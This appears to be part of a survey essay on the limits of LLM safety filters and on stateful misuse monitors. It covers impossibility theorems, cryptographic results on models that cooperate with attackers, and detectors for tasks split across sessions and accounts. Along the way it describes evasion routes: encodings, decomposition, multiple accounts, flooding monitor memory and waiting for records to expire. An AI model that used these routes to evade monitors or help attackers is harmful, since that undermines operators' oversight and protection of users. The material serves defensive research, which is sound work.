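### Harmless text that looks encoded

Blocking everything that looks encoded would make a model much less useful to programmers, although it would be simpler. Ordinary code contains Base64 images and security certificates, and long identifiers that look random. Even the word "soup" is valid Base64, although it decodes to three unreadable bytes. Requiring a minimum length and a readable result would prevent most false alarms of this kind.

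Some Latin, Greek and Cyrillic letters look identical but have different Unicode code points, and neither NFC nor NFKC merges them. Replacing every such letter with its Latin lookalike would corrupt ordinary Russian text. Flagging any text that contains two alphabets would catch a Russian question about software with an English name. Flagging only words that mix alphabets would be narrower, but would still catch "μm", the symbol for a micrometre.

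Normalisation can also change the scores of harmless text, since small formatting changes greatly affected PIGuard's false-positive rate. An operator should therefore set the threshold using harmless texts that have gone through the same steps, including code and samples of every language the service accepts.

### What the theory rules out

Adding more decoders can't make a filter complete, according to Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*. Their main theorem concerns filters that judge a model's answer by its meaning. It has three assumptions:

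- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes to its answer.
- If a text is forbidden, so is any transformed version that the user can turn back into the original.
- The filter doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse.

By this argument, the filter has to permit every answer or none. Suppose it permits "The soup is ready" and forbids some other sentence. The user might know a code in which "The soup is ready" stands for the forbidden sentence, so the filter would have to forbid "The soup is ready" too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted answer.

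This proof assumes that a filter must forbid any answer that could be in code. Real filters work with probabilities, and their operators accept some misses. The user also has to explain the code to the model, so a classifier that receives both the request and the answer may detect the explanation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover such classifiers.

Their argument about programs relies on Rice's theorem (1953). According to the theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. A filter therefore can't correctly judge every program by what it does. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real machines, but the long struggle to detect computer viruses suggests that the practical problem is also hard.

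Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a user can build a forbidden result from permitted answers if the user can ask for the parts in separate conversations and knows how to put them together. The need for that knowledge limits the argument. For example, a model that supplies single letters of the alphabet doesn't help a user obtain a forbidden text, because the user must already know the text to arrange the letters.

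### Limits that rest on cryptography

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves four related results about filters that have no access to a model's internal workings. In the table, "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzles exist | For some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones |
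| One-way functions exist, and the attacker and the model share a secret key | No efficient prompt filter can tell them apart, even if it is slower than the model |
| Public-key encryption exists, and the model has a public key | The same, even if the filter also has the public key |
| Time-lock puzzles exist | For some models and some kinds of harm, no efficient output filter can tell harmful answers from harmless ones, even if it runs for longer than the model |

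A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt it. Most cryptographers believe both exist, although nobody has proved it.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers. One design squares a number repeatedly and, after each step, keeps only the remainder from division by n, the product of two primes. With n = 33 and a starting number of 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can take a shortcut by calculating (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, finding that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, and getting the answer from 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, the primes are so large that the solver can't find them and has to do every squaring.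 If the answer unlocks a hidden message, a model with enough time to solve the puzzle can read text that a faster filter can't.

The results prove only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues designed theirs for the proof and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. The results that involve keys also need a model that cooperates with the attacker. None of the four covers a probe that reads the model's activations. The researchers defend contrived examples by pointing out that theoretical weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, someone stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed merely theoretical.

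The usual reply to these results is that an imperfect filter still makes attacks take more effort, and Glukhov and colleagues agree that detection can make a bypass harder. The attacker has to find an encoding that the model can interpret well and the filter misses, and each decoder the operator adds removes an easy option. Better filters can increase the effort further. Red-teamers, for example, took much longer to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's exchange classifier than for its separate classifiers. But people who copy a known method avoid most of that work.

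### Monitors that remember earlier requests

To detect a divided task, a monitor has to consider earlier requests as well as the current one. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) first tried a monitor that reads a user's most recent requests. It worked when many of those requests were harmful but failed when harmless ones pushed the harmful ones out of its window.

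The improved version scores every request and keeps the 30 most suspicious ones from the user's history. For each new request, a language model uses this list to predict whether the user is trying to misuse the service. In tests on histories of 10 to 400 requests, this raised the AUC of Llama-3-70B, a general language model, from 0.71 to 0.86. A smaller model trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. The method requires one more model call per request and a little storage.

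Adding harmless requests could still cause many more false alarms. This may be partly for the same reason as with long documents under the maximum rule. The 30 most suspicious of 400 harmless requests will usually look worse than the top 30 of 40.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) records what a user has obtained instead of which requests looked suspicious. Experts first list the parts that each harmful task requires. A language model then reads the assistant's side of each session and marks which parts the assistant supplied. In the party example, the list might be a cake, a hall, invitations and music. A session that produces a cake recipe gets the record 1000, and one that produces an invitation gets 0010. The software combines these into 1010, which means the user has two of the four parts. It flags the user when the share of parts obtained reaches a set level.

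The researchers compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. Magnet's F1 score was 84.0%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, can be calculated from its F1 score and recall.

| Detector | Attacks caught (recall) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judges the user's 20 most suspicious messages together | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

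Remembering earlier sessions helps a lot, but the evidence for preferring Magnet to the list of 20 messages is weaker. If about half the scenarios were attacks, the difference in recall comes to about five attacks. Magnet has an advantage when an attacker repeats the same material, because repeating a part already on its record adds nothing, while repeated messages can fill the list. With one session repeated 25 times, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the list and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. But the results for fewer repetitions were erratic, and at 15 the list did better.

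Magnet can detect only tasks that the experts have listed. Its record also never shrinks, so a web developer or chemistry teacher who uses a service for years may collect every part of some harmful task by accident. Deleting old entries would reduce this problem, but a patient attacker could then wait for them to expire.

### Several accounts

Both monitors assume that all of a person's requests come from one account. Opening a second account splits the request history, much as a chunk boundary splits a text. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) therefore group requests by meaning across accounts in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*.

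An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The software then turns the request and its context into a list of numbers representing their meaning, and adds the request to the most similar group or starts a new one. If the request scores high, or its group has collected enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether to block the request. Comparing a request with groups is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

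The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks in harmless traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its requests. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks at a false positive rate of 2.4% to 3.1%, while the ordinary monitor caught 75% at a false positive rate of 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.47%.

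The improvement shrank as harmless traffic grew, so it is probably smaller in practice, where harmful conversations are likely to be much rarer than one in a hundred. An FPR of 1.47% is also high for a large service. With a million harmless conversations a day, the monitor would interrupt 14,700 of them.

Six red-teamers with full access to the monitor attacked it for two months. They found that related requests could end up in different groups, and that ambiguous but harmless requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design in response, but they say a determined attacker can still hide some of the evidence. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar attempts across accounts.

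Grouping requests by meaning can't reveal who combines the answers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if a service can't link an attacker's accounts and the attacker can keep trying, no monitor that relies only on the requests can reliably stop divided tasks while blocking few harmless requests.

### Memory and privacy

Storage is a minor cost for a monitor that keeps little about each user. A record of 100 yes-or-no entries takes 12.5 bytes, or 1.25 gigabytes for 100 million users. Storing thirty requests of 500 bytes each would take 1.5 terabytes for the same users, which a large company can afford. Storing full conversations would take far more space.

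Some assistants also have a memory that carries information from one session to the next. Isak and Dressman left such systems out of their tests because the sessions would not be independent. They think a monitor could check this memory for signs of misuse, but that an attacker who gained control of it could make its effects last across sessions.

Privacy is a harder limit, because a service that promises to delete conversations can't keep their text for later comparison. Magnet's short record contains no text, but it still lists reasons to suspect someone, and most of the people on file will have done nothing wrong. Grouping requests across accounts intrudes further on privacy, since a model may read one customer's conversation while evaluating another's.

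Stronger identity checks would make it easier to link accounts, and charging for new accounts would make it more expensive to open many. Sun and colleagues note that strong identity checks reduce access and privacy. People who can't prove who they are, or have good reason not to, would lose the service, and the company would hold more personal data about everyone else.
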